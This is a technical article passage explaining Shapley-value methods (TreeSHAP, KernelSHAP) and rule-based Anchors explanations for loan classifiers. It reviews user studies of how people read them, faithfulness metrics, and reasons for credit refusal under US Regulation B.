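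It looks like a conditional expectation, and Kumar and colleagues classify it as one. But it uses only the correlations that the tree happens to record. Consider a classifier that approves applicants with both a stable income (A) and no past default (B). Half the applicants have A = 1, half have B = 1, and 40% have both. One tree tests A first and another tests B first, but they give the same output for every applicant. An approved applicant gets these Shapley values:

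| Value function | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Interventional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, A tested first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, B tested first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

In the first tree, v(A) is 0.8, because 80% of the training examples on the A = 1 branch also have B = 1. But v(B) is only 0.5, because the tree tests A before B and the software splits the applicants by A without taking into account that people with no past default usually have a stable income. The feature at the top of the tree gets three times as much credit as the other, and swapping the order of the tests reverses the ranking.

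Liu and colleagues prove that such differences between equivalent trees can occur, and that more data does not necessarily bring the path-dependent values closer to the interventional ones. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that the path-dependent version estimates neither the conditional nor the interventional value function, even with very large datasets. They also build two trees that compute the same function and score almost equally well on the usual tree-growing criterion, but whose top-ranked features differ over a sizeable part of the data.

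According to its documentation, SHAP by default uses the interventional version for tree models if the user supplies background data, and the path-dependent version otherwise. The documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 background examples. Because a user can select a version without noticing, anyone reading a SHAP chart for a tree model needs to know whether the analyst supplied background data.

### Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

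An exact calculation for a general model requires v(S) for all 2ᵈ feature sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features. Permutation sampling uses a random selection of feature orders instead of all of them. The software picks an order and a background applicant, then changes the background applicant's features to the explained applicant's values one at a time in that order. It credits each feature with the change in output that follows its switch.

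Suppose the background applicant has A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, and the order is A, C, B. The output starts at 0. Switching A to 1 produces an approval (+1), switching C to 0 produces a refusal (−1), and switching B to 1 produces an approval (+1). One draw is a poor estimate, but the average over many draws approaches the interventional Shapley values. The variance of this average is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws.

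KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It fits an additive model in which the predicted output for a set S is φ₀ plus the φ values of the features in S. The fit minimises the squared differences from v(S), and each set has the weight

(d − 1) / [n × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where n is the number of sets of the same size as S. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the software makes the additive model match those two exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME, an earlier method that also fits a local linear model, uses weights that its developers chose by judgement, and its coefficients generally differ from the Shapley values.

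In the loan example, the six other sets all have a weight of 1/3. Write a, b and c for the three values. The exact matches require φ₀ = 3/8 and a + b + c = 5/8, and the squared differences for the six sets then add up to

(a − 3/8)² + (a − 1/2)² + (b − 1/8)² + (b − 1/2)² + (c + 1/8)² + c²

Under the constraint, the total is smallest when a = 5/12, b = 7/24 and c = −1/12, the same values as before. For A alone, the additive model predicts 19/24, while v(A) is 18/24. They differ because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce a classifier whose features interact.

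With more features, KernelSHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large sets. For ten features, a set with one member has 70 times the weight of a set with five. The software evaluates only a sample of the sets, so the results are estimates. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than permutation sampling to reach similar accuracy. Both methods work on a model that the user can only query.

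### TreeSHAP and the leaves of a tree

TreeSHAP calculates exact values for the chosen value function, but it requires access to the trees. By additivity, the values for an ensemble are the sum of the values for its trees, and the values for a tree are likewise the sum of the values for its leaves. Wettenstein and colleagues write the path-dependent contribution of one leaf to v(S) as the leaf's output multiplied by one factor for each feature on its path. For a known feature, the factor is 1 if the applicant passes the leaf's tests on it and 0 otherwise. For an unknown feature, it is the share of training examples that took the path's branch at those tests.

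The loan tree that tests A, then B, then C has two approval leaves. The refusal leaves have an output of 0 and contribute nothing. If the training data contain equal numbers of all eight kinds of applicant, the calculation is:

| Approval leaf | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | +3/8 | +3/8 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 | +1/24 | −1/12 | −1/12 |
| Total | +5/12 | +7/24 | −1/12 |

The applicant reaches the first leaf. With no features known, the second leaf adds 1/8 to the expected output, because one in eight training examples reaches it. Learning that A = 1 doubles this contribution, while learning that B = 1 or C = 0 reduces it to zero. All of C's negative value therefore comes from the second leaf, which the applicant never reaches and which approves people with collateral despite a past default.

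TreeSHAP calculates each leaf's contribution for all feature sets together. As Lundberg and colleagues describe, it goes down the tree and tracks the proportion of feature sets that would reach each node, separately for each set size because the Shapley weight depends on the size. At a leaf, it removes each feature on the path in turn to find that feature's contribution. The running time depends on the number of leaves and the depth of the trees, and no longer doubles with every extra feature.

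The interventional version compares the applicant with one background example at a time. At each split where both would take the same branch, the algorithm follows that branch. Where they would take different branches, it follows both and records whose feature value each branch requires. At each leaf, the number of feature values required from each person determines the Shapley weights. The algorithm then averages the results over the background examples. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background examples in their experiments.

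An older shortcut, the Saabas method, follows only the applicant's path through the tree and credits each tested feature with the change in the average output at that step. This amounts to using a single order of the features. C gets 0 in the loan tree that tests B second, but in the equivalent tree that tests C second it gets −1/4, as in the second row of the table of orders. The SHAP software still offers the Saabas method as a fast approximation, with a warning that it gives too much weight to tests low in the tree.

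### Labels, probabilities and log-odds

The loan classifier's output is a label, so its Shapley values divide a change in the approval rate. Most classifiers calculate a score and then apply a threshold to get a label. SHAP can divide the score instead, and the type of score varies with the model. SHAP's documentation lists log-odds as the default for XGBoost and LightGBM, two boosted-tree packages, and probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and positive when p is higher.

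The choice can change which feature ranks first. Suppose a lender's model starts with log-odds of −1 for approval, adds 2 for a stable income and subtracts 10 for a past default. The lender approves when the log-odds are above 0. Half the applicants have a stable income, one in five has a past default, and the two features are independent. The values for an applicant with a stable income and no past default are:

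| Output divided | Stable income | No past default |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +1.00 | +2.00 |
| Probability | +0.21 | +0.12 |
| Label | +0.45 | +0.15 |

The clean record matters twice as much as the income on the log-odds scale, but income matters more on the other two scales. A past default makes approval extremely unlikely, and the whole drop of 10 counts on the log-odds scale even though the probability can't fall below zero. Dividing the label has a different drawback, because it ignores how close a case is to the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, an increase in probability from 60% to 90% adds nothing to a feature's Shapley value.

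Log-odds values are also hard to explain to an applicant. A value of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. A user can convert the total to a probability, but not each feature's share separately. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values for this conversion. SHAP can divide a tree model's probability among the features directly, but its built-in probability setting requires the interventional version and therefore background data.

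Numeric labels cause a further problem when there are more than two classes. In one of Létoffé and colleagues' examples, the classes are numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the value function averages these numbers. If the numbers are only names, renumbering the classes would change the Shapley values without changing any decision. Explaining the probability of one class at a time avoids this problem.

### From individual values to a global ranking

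Analysts usually rank features for the classifier as a whole by averaging each feature's absolute Shapley values over many inputs. Without the absolute values, positive and negative contributions would cancel out. Over the eight equally likely loan applicants, the averages are 3/8 for A and 1/8 each for B and C. B and C tie because they play the same role in the classifier.

The global average doesn't show the direction of each effect or how much it varies between people. For an applicant with a stable income and a past default, collateral has a value of +7/24 if they offer it and −7/24 if they don't. In magnitude, both are more than twice the global average of 1/8. A large effect on a few people can also almost disappear in the average. A feature that changes the output by 0.5 for only one person in 50 has the same average as one that changes it by 0.01 for everyone.

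Lundberg and colleagues found that, in a model of mortality among 14,407 Americans, many medical test results had low global importance but a very large effect on the predicted risk of a few people. A bar chart of averages hid these cases, so the researchers plotted one dot per person for each feature, which shows the size, direction and frequency of the effects together.

A global ranking also depends on the population. If everyone in the lender's data had a stable income, A's average would be zero, even though the classifier would still refuse anyone without a stable income. A high average also shows only that a feature moves the output, possibly in the wrong direction. SAGE, a global method that Sarpong and Commey discuss, addresses this by defining v(S) as how well the model predicts the true outcomes using only the features in S. Its Shapley values divide the model's predictive performance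 among the features, so a feature that makes the predictions worse can get a negative value.

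## Which can people read and use?

The lender could give the approved applicant either a rule or a chart of Shapley values. To find out whether people can use such explanations, some researchers ask them to rate how clear an explanation is or how much they trust it. Others test simulatability, which is whether people can predict the model's output (forward) or work out how to change it (counterfactual). Still others ask people to make a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and check whether the explanation improves their decision. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

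Many experiments that compared rules with feature weights took the weights from LIME or a linear surrogate rather than SHAP. Those weights mean something different from Shapley values.

### Liking an explanation

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study, cardiovascular healthcare professionals strongly supported SHAP as a way to understand a model's predictions and praised the charts' bars and colours for giving a quick overview. But one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and several found the axis labels and units unclear until someone explained them. Participants also asked for lines marking normal or threshold values. Plain SHAP bar charts lack the thresholds that rules contain.

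One clinician liked the chart because its top feature "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". This is weak evidence that the clinician learned anything about the model, because a chart that confirms its reader's beliefs will seem sensible whether or not it describes the model correctly.

Acceptance of a model's advice is also a poor measure of understanding. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after a decision-support system gave them results only, results with SHAP values, or a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with either of the other outputs, and acceptance correlated with trust and satisfaction.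 This shows that the clinical explanation was more persuasive, but a useful explanation should sometimes lead a doctor to reject the advice, because the advice is sometimes wrong.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that people's own ratings of usefulness and ease often don't correlate with objective measures of understanding, so this section gives more weight to the tests below than to the ratings.

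### Early tests of rules and weights

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their Anchors rules on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students saw explanations of a few predictions and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. Their predictions had higher precision and took less effort with anchors than with linear explanations from LIME. The study did not test SHAP.

The students could also answer "I don't know", which suits rules. Someone who has read *if A and B, approve* can be certain about two of the eight possible loan applicants and decline to answer for the other six, making no mistakes but answering only a quarter of the questions. Hase and Bansal (2020) required an answer for every input. They tested LIME and Anchors, among other methods, but not SHAP. According to Bin Rawshan and colleagues, Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped people predict a model's output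 more than rules did, while neither had a clear advantage in counterfactual tasks. The option to decline plausibly explains part of the disagreement, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Other early experiments tested rules without comparing them to attributions. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples in a system that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Rules helped participants identify the feature that determined the advice and increased their sense of understanding. But both kinds of explanation persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

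*Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment in which people used a set of decision rules to predict a system's output and to answer counterfactual questions. They predicted the output quickly and accurately, and found the task easy. They were slower and less accurate on the counterfactual questions, and found them harder. People can predict an output by checking which rule's conditions the input meets, but to change the output they must find a change to the input that makes a different rule apply.

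### Decision trees against linear weights

Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared rules with weights in a study of 340 people recruited online. The participants had to predict the outputs of a small neural network that classified either wines as high or low quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each input had six features, such as a wine's alcohol content or a mushroom's height.

One group of participants saw a decision tree that imitated the network, another saw a list of factors from a linear surrogate (a logistic regression), and a third saw the tree on some trials and the factors on others. The list had one factor per feature. To use it, a participant multiplied each feature's value by its factor and added up the results, and the sign of the total gave the class. The trees had a depth of 2 or 3, and the linear models used 3 or 6 features. The researchers chose inputs for which both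 kinds of surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time, so neither kind had an advantage in fidelity.

Each participant made 40 forward predictions and learned the network's actual output after each one. The explanation was visible on some trials and hidden on others, when participants had to rely on memory. They then completed 40 counterfactual trials, in which they changed one feature to try to reverse the network's output. These are the main significant differences between the tree and factor groups:

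| Task | Data | Rules (tree) | Weights (linear factors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output from memory | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the output | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would be right half the time on the prediction tasks. With the mushroom data, rules had a clear advantage when people could see them. The relationships in these data were less linear, which favours a tree, and the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. The advantage therefore depends partly on the data and may not hold in general.

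Hiding the explanation lowered the accuracy of the group with rules from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine, while the group with weights did about as well from memory. An earlier session, in which 24 students thought aloud as they worked, suggests why. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall the first feature, its threshold, the correct branch and then the next feature. One student remembered a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72. Students with weights had to remember much less, for instance that a mushroom's width counted towards one class and its height towards the other. They had more trouble when the total was close to zero, because rough arithmetic was no longer enough.

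The low score of 26.8% in the counterfactual task for wine reflects errors in the surrogate as well as the difficulty of reading it. A change succeeded only if it reversed the network's output, not just the surrogate's. If the tree's threshold for alcohol is 11% but the network changes its output at 11.5%, a participant who raises the alcohol to 11.1% has used the tree correctly and still fails. People with rules made smaller changes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also simulated the participants with a cognitive model, and its success rate rose when it moved features further past the threshold. On mushrooms, rules and weights did not differ significantly in the counterfactual task.

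In the think-aloud session, students sometimes skipped the reasoning and repeated a change they had used earlier, even though it might not work for the new input. People given rules did this on an estimated 43% of counterfactual trials, according to the cognitive model.

The size of the explanation made no significant difference, but the study tested only a narrow range of sizes. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, and trees in real models can be far deeper. The researchers also excluded 300 people, nearly half of those who attempted the study, for failing simple comprehension questions about the interface and the explanations. Applicants who receive an explanation from a bank might therefore do worse than the 340 who reached the main task. Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment compares rules with weights but does not measure how much either improves on giving no explanation.

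### What carries over to Shapley values

The weights in this experiment came from a linear surrogate, which uses the same weights for every input, unlike Shapley values, which are specific to a single input. The loan classifier has a simple set of surrogate weights, with 2 points for a stable income, 1 for no past default and 1 for collateral. Approving every applicant with at least 3 points reproduces all eight outputs, so anyone who remembers the weights and the threshold can predict the decision for any applicant.

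Shapley values can't be reused in this way, because the same feature can have a different value for each applicant. For the approved applicant without collateral, having no past default is worth +7/24. For the applicant with all three features in their favour, it is worth only +1/12, because stable income and collateral would have been enough for approval without it. The accuracy of people who memorised linear factors is therefore weak evidence of how well people would predict a model's decisions after studying SHAP charts.

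SHAP explanations are awkward to test by forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for a given input. If a chart shows the base value and the Shapley values for that input, people can add them up to get the output. If it shows them for another input, people have to guess whether the values still apply.

The findings about how people read weights are more likely to carry over to SHAP charts, which also show positive and negative contributions. People may again look at the sign of the largest contributions and ignore the rest. Reading a SHAP chart takes less arithmetic than the linear factors did, because the software has already calculated each contribution. Close cases could still be difficult, since small contributions can decide the output when the large ones nearly cancel.

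The evidence for rules is similarly limited. The 78.7% figure is evidence for small surrogate trees, not local rules, because the participants saw a whole tree, which gives a prediction for every input. A single anchor or minimal sufficient set covers only some inputs.

### Loan decisions with SHAP and Anchors

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, tested SHAP itself. They asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. One group had no AI help, and another saw the prediction of a random forest of 100 trees without an explanation. Each of the other four groups saw the prediction with a different explanation: a SHAP bar chart, an Anchors rule, three similar past applications, or three counterfactual versions of the application. The rule appeared as a table of conditions with its precision and coverage. Everyone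 who saw the prediction also saw the forest's confidence in it and the forest's accuracy on test data (83%).

After eight practice loans with feedback, each participant decided eight more. The researchers chose these so that the forest was right on only five, to see whether people would reject bad advice. A decision counted as correct if it matched the true outcome in the data, so the study measured whether an explanation helps people make good decisions, not whether they can predict the forest's output.

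Cau and Spano had expected SHAP to improve accuracy the most, but its effect did not reach the significance threshold of 0.01 they had set (p = 0.035). Neither did the effect of counterfactuals (p = 0.015), and direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences. With about 48 people per group, the study could have missed a modest advantage for rules or SHAP, but a large one is unlikely.

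The forest's stated confidence had a much larger effect. High confidence more than tripled the odds that a participant would agree with the prediction. Participants also found it easier to decide when confidence was high, although the researchers had included high-confidence predictions that were wrong.

An explanation of a prediction doesn't necessarily help someone judge whether the prediction is right. Suppose the lender's classifier approves an applicant who later fails to repay. The rule *if A and B, approve* is still exactly true of the classifier, and the Shapley values still add up to its output. To spot the mistake, a loan officer has to know something about lending that the classifier doesn't capture. Explanations can help by drawing attention to a suspicious feature. In an exploratory analysis by Cau and Spano, counterfactuals appear to have improved accuracy mainly on the loans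 that the forest got wrong.

Participants found SHAP charts significantly easier to understand than counterfactuals, even though counterfactuals came closest to improving their decisions. Twelve people called rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 said they were hard to understand or lacked reasoning. Eight people found SHAP helpful, and ten wanted to know why features had received their weights.

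### Charts and text

The same explanation can appear as a sentence, a list or a chart, and SHAP's software offers several charts. A bar chart gives each feature a bar to the left or right of zero. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the base value to the prediction. A force plot places the positive and negative contributions on either side of the prediction, as if pushing against each other.

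*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared these charts in two experiments with 546 people in total, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The charts explained a boosted-tree model's predictions of house prices. Each participant saw two kinds of chart and answered nine questions about each, covering which features mattered most, whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and what several features contributed together.

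People did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even though waterfall plots are designed to show how contributions add up. They did worse with force plots in the first experiment, especially if they saw one first. Changing the layout of the waterfall and force plots in the second experiment did not clearly improve the results. The researchers tentatively recommend the plain bar chart.

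Questions about combined contributions and direction were hard with every chart. In the first experiment, the researchers estimated from their statistical model that a typical participant with a bar chart had about an 87% chance of correctly answering a question about the most important features, but only about a 49% chance for combined contributions and 44% for direction.

Participants who found a chart more informative also tended to score higher. The exception was participants who reported knowing more about AI, who rated the charts as more informative but scored slightly lower.

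An online experiment with 280 people compared rules from Anchors with attributions from LIME, not SHAP, in both text and graphic form. A third group saw counterfactuals, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The model predicted either obesity or the risk that a defendant would reoffend, and participants had to pick out the features it had used. On the obesity task, the explanation had named a median of about 90% of the features chosen by people who saw rules, compared with just above 50% for people who saw LIME attributions. People who saw counterfactuals did no better than the control group.

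This task tests whether people can identify the features in an explanation, which is much easier than predicting a model's output. The rules also included extra information showing how much each condition raised the rule's precision. For example, one rule reached 50% precision with a family history of obesity, 71% when an age range was added, and then 90% with a lack of exercise.

Presenting explanations as text or as charts affected understanding and confidence differently. On the obesity task, people given rules or LIME found more of the relevant features with text than with a chart, while people given counterfactuals did better with charts. Charts raised people's confidence in their answers more than text did. A bank that asked customers which format they trusted could therefore choose the one they understood less well.

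### How people misread Shapley values and rules

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) attributes much of this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand a system in more detail than they do. Explanations that seem easy may make the problem worse. Cau and Spano cite earlier research in which the explanations people found easy to understand were also more misleading.

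People often mistake a feature's Shapley value in SHAP for the effect of changing that feature. Collaris and colleagues asked participants what would happen to the predicted house price if a certain feature increased, and 91% said that it would rise or fall, although the charts did not contain the answer. A Shapley value concerns only the feature's current value, so it does not show how the model would respond to a different one. The researchers suspect that participants relied on common sense, for example that more crime lowers house prices, and so confused the housing market with the model's behavior.

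Bar charts may encourage people to misread Shapley values as estimates of how the output changes when a feature changes slightly. LIME's coefficients do approximate that change, and they usually appear in the same kind of chart, so readers can't tell from the bars alone which of the two they are seeing.

The loan classifier shows how wrong this reading can be. For the approved applicant, having no past default has a Shapley value of +7/24, but a past default would have changed the output from 1 to 0, a drop more than three times as large. The mistake can be more serious for a refused applicant. For one with no stable income, a past default and no collateral, the Shapley values are −5/24 for income and −1/12 for each of the other two features. Because income has by far the largest negative value, the applicant might conclude that a steady job would secure the loan, but the classifier also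 requires either a clean record or collateral.

The corresponding mistake with rules is to treat a sufficient condition as a necessary one. In everyday speech, people often take "if" to mean "only if". A parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can watch television" usually means there will be no television otherwise. A customer who reads *if A and B, approve* the same way will conclude that nobody with a past default can get a loan. This customer might never apply, even though an applicant with a past default can be approved if they have a stable income and collateral.

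Applicants can misread a rule for a refusal, as they can misread Shapley values, and conclude that a stable income is enough for approval. For the applicant with nothing in their favour, one correct rule is *if not A, refuse*. It means that every applicant without a stable income will be refused, but not that every applicant with one will be approved. A counterfactual explanation would show this applicant that they need both a stable income and collateral.

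## What makes each faithful, and how faithful are they?

People can read an explanation correctly and still form a false belief about the model, because the explanation may be wrong. To check it, they need to know what it describes. A rule and a set of Shapley values describe different properties of the model, so evidence that supports one can be irrelevant to the other.

### What each explanation claims

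According to a rule, the classifier gives a certain output wherever the rule's conditions hold. Anyone who can query the classifier can test this by looking for exceptions. For the loan classifier, the rule *if A, approve* has one exception, the applicant with a stable income, a past default and no collateral.

The number of exceptions to a rule depends on which inputs the tester tries. Suppose a bank's classifier approves applicants with a stable income, rejects all others, and ignores home ownership. If nine in ten homeowners who apply have a stable income, the rule *if the applicant owns a home, approve* has a precision of 90% among real applicants. If the tester instead tries equal numbers of homeowners with stable and unstable incomes, the precision drops to 50%. Few exceptions among real applicants show that a rule predicts the output well, but not that the classifier uses the features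 in the rule.

A Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when a feature is revealed, taken over all orders. A single input cannot contradict an average, so there are no exceptions to count. The calculation forces the values to have the right sum, so checking the sum does not test whether each value is accurate. In the earlier example of permutation sampling, one order and one background applicant gave +1 for A, +1 for B and −1 for C. These add up exactly to the difference between the two applicants' outputs, but they are far from the values for the whole population (+5/12, +7/24 and −1/12).

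A Shapley-value explanation can be wrong in its estimate or its value function. An analyst can detect a poor estimate by repeating the calculation with new random samples and checking whether the values change. More computation does not fix an unsuitable value function. The approved homeowner's conditional value of +0.2 for owning a home is calculated correctly, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the classifier uses home ownership.

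### Measures that count agreement

Let f be the classifier, g a surrogate, r a rule, x the input being explained, and z an input drawn at random from some population. The fidelity of g is P(g(z) = f(z)), and the precision of r is P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies r).

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two more, which they apply to many kinds of explanation:

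consistency = P(f(z) = f(x) | z receives the same explanation as x)

sufficiency = P(f(z) = f(x) | the explanation of x also applies to z)

Suppose an applicant has all three features, A, B and C, in their favour, and the software explains their approval with the rule *if A and C, approve*. The rule *if A and B, approve* also applies to this applicant, so they count towards that rule's sufficiency but not its consistency. For an anchor, sufficiency is the same as precision.

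For a surrogate tree, consistency and sufficiency are equal because each input reaches exactly one leaf. They differ from fidelity because they compare the classifier's outputs for applicants in the same leaf with one another, rather than with the leaf's prediction. The crude surrogate that approves everyone with a stable income has a fidelity of 7/8. One of its leaves contains only refusals, so any two applicants there get the same output. In the other, the classifier approves 3/4 of applicants, so two random applicants get the same output with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8. The tree's consistency is the average of 1 and 5/8, which is 13/16.

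Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency. Two inputs with identical Shapley values must have the same output, because the output is the sum of those values plus a base value shared by all inputs. This guarantee is weak because identical values are rare. All eight loan applicants have different sets of Shapley values, so the guarantee does not apply to any pair of them. It is unclear how sufficient SHAP is, because a set of Shapley values does not indicate which other inputs it applies to.

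Consistency is also hard to measure because explanations rarely repeat. When the researchers estimated it from samples on six datasets, unrounded SHAP values scored between 0 and 0.03, although the true figure is 1, because the estimator scores any explanation that appears only once as 0. Coarser rounding raised the estimate to 0.95 on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, but left it at 0 on a chess dataset.

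High scores can be just as misleading. An explanation of a film review that highlights every word is perfectly consistent and sufficient, because only an identical review matches it, but the reader learns nothing from it. Precision has to be weighed against coverage for the same reason. For one person in the Adult data, raising the Anchors threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the estimated sufficiency from 0.95 to 0.98 but reduced the number of people in the test data to whom the rule applied from 7,438 to 1,690.

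Which method is most consistent can also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the Adult records into two groups with different proportions of high earners and explained the same model in each. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.93), and rounded SHAP values had the highest in the other (0.89). A bank that tests its explanations on last year's applicants may therefore need to test them again if it starts lending to different people.

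### Measures that remove features

Many other measures remove or change features and record what happens to the model's score. Let s(x) be the score for the class that the model predicted, such as its probability. Let φ be the list of attributions and R the set of features that the explanation selects. Three common measures are:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

sufficiency gap = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

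comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

In the first formula, I is a random change to the input, φ·I is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two drops, so lower is better. The sufficiency gap should also be low, because the selected features should be enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing those features should lower the score. DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced the last two measures in 2020, call the sufficiency gap "sufficiency", but Dasgupta and colleagues use that name for a different measure.

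The loan classifier illustrates all three if removing a feature means averaging over its possible values, as in the Shapley calculation. For the approved applicant, the rule *if A and B, approve* has a sufficiency gap of 0, because A and B alone guarantee approval. Its comprehensiveness is 3/4, because the chance of approval drops from 1 to 1/4 when only the lack of collateral is known. The rule *if A, approve* does worse on both, with a gap of 1/4 and comprehensiveness of 1/2.

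For infidelity, we can compare the Shapley values with a simpler measure, the drop in the chance of approval from removing each feature alone. This drop is 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C.

| Attributions for A, B and C | Infidelity, removing one feature | Infidelity, removing one or two features |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 5/12, 7/24, −1/12 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Single-removal drops: 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 0.021 |

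Changing how many features the test removes is enough to reverse the ranking. The single-removal drops are perfect on the first test because they are exactly what it measures. They do worse on the second test, which also removes pairs. For example, they predict a drop of 1 when A and B are both removed, but the actual drop is 3/4. The second test averages over the same six feature sets as the KernelSHAP regression for this classifier, and both weight the sets equally. Shapley values therefore have the smallest error on the second test of any three numbers that add up to 5/8.

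Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, the sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness can all contradict one another. They construct a model with four yes/no features that scores 20 when all four are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three sets of attributions for that output, selecting the top two features from each.

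| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The attributions in the top row exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 are nearly useless by themselves, since the score falls to 1 when only they remain. The model is not especially unusual, because adding a feature never lowers its score.

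Measurement error cannot explain the contradictions, since every figure in the table is exact. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but that a list of attributions alone does not specify what is being claimed about the model. A reader could take the list as a prediction of what happens when features change, as a ranking, or as a selection of the features that matter most. They propose deciding what the explanation is for, then justifying which inputs to compare, how to judge the model's response and how to combine the results. Their argument covers only tests that compare the outputs of a fixed model. Someone who thinks an explanation must follow the model's internal computation would reject all three measures.

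### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant their principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, these reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender must include every principal reason but doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

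Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing these reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed it in 2022, and the bank later sought to patent it. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It calculates a Shapley value for each factor, using the reference profile to fill in missing feature values, and lists the factors with the largest Shapley values.

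The choice of reference profile affects the result. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate the procedure with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature, but also discuss profiles closer to the approval threshold. Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile near the threshold because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One method suggested in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A much stronger reference profile would also include shortfalls that many approved applicants share.

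Interactions are harder to settle. In an example from the same analysis, a short credit history and high credit utilisation (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
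| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries, even though correcting the credit history or the utilisation would help more. If the utilisation figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Suppose the lender refuses whenever the four factors together add more than 6, and this applicant's total is 9.5. Correcting the delinquency alone leaves 6.5, and correcting the inquiries alone leaves 7, so the lender would still refuse. Correcting either the credit history or the utilisation alone leaves 5.5, so the lender would approve. Each minimal sufficient set for the refusal contains both the credit history and the utilisation, plus either the delinquency or the inquiries. A rule would therefore include the two factors that the Shapley notice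 leaves out.

Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so this ranking would ignore both. Shapley values would divide the penalty between them. Ranking by Shapley value makes sense if a principal reason is one that accounts for a large share of the score. But the regulation does not define the term that way, and one purpose of the notices is to help people correct errors and improve their applications.

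### Two correct explanations of one prediction

Shapley values and sufficient sets can differ even for a model simple enough to read. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, describe a hypothetical program that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good", and 0 if none of these appear. Consider a review that calls a film both "nice" and "very good", which scores 0.9:

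| Word | Shapley value | In the minimal sufficient set? |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | yes |
| nice | 0.367 | no |
| very | 0.116 | yes |

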